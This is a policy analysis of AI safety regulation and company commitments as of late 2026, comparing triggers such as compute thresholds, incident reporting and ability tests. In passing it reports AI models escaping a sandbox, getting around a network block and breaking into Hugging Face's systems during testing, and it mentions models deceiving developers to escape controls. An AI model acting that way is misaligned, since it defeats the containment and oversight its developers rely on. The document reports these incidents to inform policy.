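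Some scholars go further and treat human extinction as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit however unlikely extinction is. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could also be infinite, because a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is a good reply, because one could then argue that both a ban and a rush to build have infinite value.

But they come close to making the same mistake. They say that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money and effort on keeping options open, and that a 5% chance of a positive effect would repay the cost a thousand times over. A 5% chance of success can justify a very large budget, but the second billion pounds will usually achieve less than the first, and other programmes need the money too.

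A better test is how much a measure changes the chance of disaster, whatever the starting chance. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 trillion and a safeguard costs £1 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.01 percentage points. Its supporters should be able to explain how it would do that, and why the same money would not achieve more elsewhere. If a measure fails this test, describing a worse disaster does not justify it without evidence that the measure would prevent that disaster.

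Much of the case for preparing does not depend on tiny probabilities. Economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 14%, and people insure against much less likely events. In the invented example, building capacity also helps in the steady world, so it has a lower expected loss than waiting (5.7 against 10.9) even if the rapid world is impossible. The case for restricting now depends much more on how likely the rapid world is and how bad it would be.

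## Laws and company commitments that depend on what AI turns out to do

Laws and company policies can state in advance what evidence would call for action, as Dean Ball did for his own views. They do this with a trigger, an observable fact that brings a duty into force, so lawmakers and companies do not first have to agree on how fast AI will improve. The main rules as of late 2026 use five kinds of trigger.

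| Trigger | Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, extra duties for the largest general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Company size | Illinois SB 315, reports and independent audits for large developers | Starts in January 2027 |
| Incident | California SB 53, report within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| Incident | New York RAISE Act, report within 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
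| Date | EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Measured ability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | In use; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August |
| Measured ability | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Rewritten in February without the earlier pledge to pause |

Under the American laws, developers' duties depend on a combination of factors. New York's RAISE Act covers developers above a compute threshold, gives the larger ones more duties, and requires all of them to report serious incidents.

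### Compute and company size

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The number of calculations is a convenient trigger because a company knows it before training starts and can hardly dispute it.

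But compute becomes a worse guide to danger over time. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they grow tenfold in about 17 months, and a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models soon covers many ordinary ones. This would happen even if AI progress plateaued. If chips give 40% more compute per dollar each year, a run that just crosses the threshold will cost a tenth as much after seven years, so small firms with harmless products would have to comply. In a rapid takeoff, the threshold would cover the biggest models but could miss a smaller one that reached the same ability through better methods. The European Commission can adjust the threshold or add individual models, but this helps only if it notices the problem in time.

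New York's threshold is ten times as high. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as for the original training. Including these later stages matters now that companies spend much more on them, but the threshold still excludes the compute a model uses to reason about each question.

New York places heavier duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and register with the state. If AI stays modest, the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the paperwork. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could build one of the world's most dangerous models if AI advances rapidly, and it would face only the lighter duties.

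The large companies can easily afford either to comply or to pay the fines. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or about $138 million for Anthropic based on its 2025 revenue. Illinois relies more on inspection and adds independent audits of whether companies follow their safety rules.

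### Incidents and dates

A duty to report AI accidents puts almost no burden on companies while nothing goes wrong. If AI stays modest, the regulator will receive few reports, which would be useful evidence that the dangers were smaller than feared. If AI advances rapidly, reports of small accidents could warn the regulator of a large one, provided that the small ones come first and companies have to report them.

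New York's and California's AI safety laws may not cover some early warnings of danger. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, but nobody was hurt. California's definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the break-in qualifies. A law meant to collect early warnings should clearly cover such a break-in.

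In New York, the 72 hours start when a company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Companies must also alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state's public records law doesn't cover the reports, so other researchers and the public may never learn from them.

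New York also requires large developers to write quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This may be the law's most valuable rule, because it gives at least one regulator information about the hidden in-house models that worry Ajeya Cotra. But in a rapid takeoff, those models could become much more capable between summaries.

Fixed dates are the crudest trigger for a law because they bring it into force regardless of what AI can do. The EU's AI law originally required companies whose AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place to meet its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The duties make most sense if AI stays modest, since biased hiring software harms people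 even if it never improves. The delay spares companies from guessing what the standards will require, but leaves applicants without protection for another 16 months.

If AI improves quickly, the rules may be outdated by the time they take effect. If the leading time horizon doubles every 122 days from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, it will reach about 530 hours by December 2027, or more than three months of full-time work. Rules written for software that ranks job applications would then apply to agents that could run much of a personnel department.

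### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment specifies an ability, a test for it, the safeguards it requires, and someone to check that the company acts. The company has to run the tests regardless, but the safeguards apply only if the ability appears, and as soon as it does. In principle, such a commitment suits a wide range of forecasts better than any of the other triggers.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a company commitment that depends on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, defines "Critical" cybersecurity skill as finding unknown security flaws and developing ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might reach this level, and concluded after further tests that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, which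 meant stronger safeguards. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore set the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and supplied the people who checked its decisions.

A company also has to decide how sure it must be before it acts. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. A cautious test flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 80, so it misses two dangerous models and raises eight false alarms. A stricter test might flag only half of the dangerous models and 1% of the rest, missing ten and raising about one false alarm. If AI stays modest and none of the 100 models is dangerous, the cautious test still raises ten false alarms and delays ten useful products. OpenAI took the cautious approach in its August warning, which seems right for an ability that could let one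 model break into many systems.

### What the companies did in 2026

The year gave these commitments their first serious trial. The table lists the main pauses and delays.

| When | Company | What came before | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it | Frontier training |
| September | OpenAI | A model in training got around a network block | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |
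| Autumn | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra needed more time to meet safety standards | The model's release |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to the company | Early training of its next model, for six weeks, and general release of new advanced models |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports the August pause, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes Anthropic's delays.

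OpenAI stopped valuable work more than once, which many sceptics of voluntary pledges would not have predicted. But accidents seem to have prompted its training pauses more than its written thresholds did. After the Critical designation, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with a release within days. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, demand for Astra had strained OpenAI's computers so much that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. The framework allowed the release because it calls for adequate safeguards, not a halt, but outsiders had little way to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

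OpenAI also began changing the framework while it was using it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Accepting that much overhead shows that OpenAI is taking the problem seriously, but because it can rewrite its own rules in the middle of a crisis, it can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

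From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a pause by one company in a close race might only let a less careful company take the lead. But if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

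The new policy relies more on public goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them early, for an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The company archives goals that it has completed or substantially changed. The archive makes changes visible but doesn't bind the company to any particular goal.

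Anthropic was in a strong position when it did slow down in November. Claude Fable 5.2 had just reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the company's shares rose on the news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delays were also short. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and 6% in 11 days.

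In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. A law that requires companies to publish a safety framework can't ensure that they follow it. Anthropic, he notes, wrote one to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

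### Transparency first, binding tests later

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has changed his view of how much law AI needs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he explains why his company had mostly asked for transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024 it suspected that AI could one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would supply the evidence for better laws.

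He had learned this from Anthropic's own policy. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while the list omits some of the largest dangers. A company can revise its list much faster than a legislature can revise a statute.

By June he thought there was enough evidence, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous a model could be in cybersecurity. He compared AI to aircraft and proposed compulsory outside tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. He thought stricter measures should wait until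 AI looks more like nuclear material.

This design combines two triggers that make up for each other's weaknesses. Compute determines which models are tested, so a regulator needn't examine every chatbot, and the measured ability determines what happens next. If AI proved modest, a few companies would pay for tests that their models passed. In a rapid takeoff, someone outside the company could stop a release. The proposal still doesn't address dangerous models that their developers never release.

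Amodei's later essays address that problem more directly. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators inside companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of development, and talks with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into principles for a law, including a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without people. He rejects a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states would continue, the benefits would be lost, and careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the last point without arguing for it, and that he never says whether he would want a pause that every country joined.

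Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If a new generation takes three months to develop, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 15%. If AI could produce a new generation every two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. The rule slows development more when progress is faster, as a good trigger should, but a fixed wait could not control a very fast cycle for long.

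OpenAI published its own plan within hours of the November essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president. Companies would agree limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model passed one. OpenAI wants to base the limits on its perplexity measure and other tests, but that measure does not capture the gains from reasoning methods. Laboratories' figures are also hard to compare, and nobody outside OpenAI can check its published figures. The plan leaves open who would enforce the limits.

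Companies may also be unable to slow down together without a law. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in California in September argue that the leading AI companies broke antitrust rules by agreeing to slow down, because subscribers would get less for their money. A column in the Financial Express reports the case, along with a complaint from venture capitalists that the market leaders only want to protect their lead. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI can afford tests that a new rival might not be able to afford. It is a good reason to have someone other than the market leaders design the tests, but a weak argument against testing.

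### The case against regulation and the White House accord

President Trump rejects most of this. He has called fears of rogue AI a hoax and says that slowing down would let China get ahead. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, treats AI failures as an engineering problem, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks control of AI by a single company or government is the greater danger. The administration has also opposed state laws that only require transparency. In February 2026 it told Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not pass the senate.

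The economic argument for overriding state AI laws is that their differences will slow AI's adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate therefore depends on AI having large economic effects, and keeping the state laws would lose little revenue if AI stays modest. If AI does have such effects, the dangers that the laws address are probably larger too.

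A more careful version of the argument accepts disclosure but objects to detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That is close to Amodei's position before 2026. The paper and Amodei now differ mainly on whether there is now enough evidence to go beyond transparency requirements.

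The administration's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

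If AI stays modest, the accord is an easy way to get most of what a transparency law would provide. If AI takes off rapidly, the accord would depend on the goodwill of companies in a close race, and Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in that kind of race. The accord has no trigger of its own either. It says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops, but not what would have to happen first.

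The state laws may also not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the department and xAI. Some members of Congress want to override state laws for a fixed period. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to one such plan at a December debate, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years.

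The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It originally barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand, and wants companies to disclose how much AI is doing to build its own successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.
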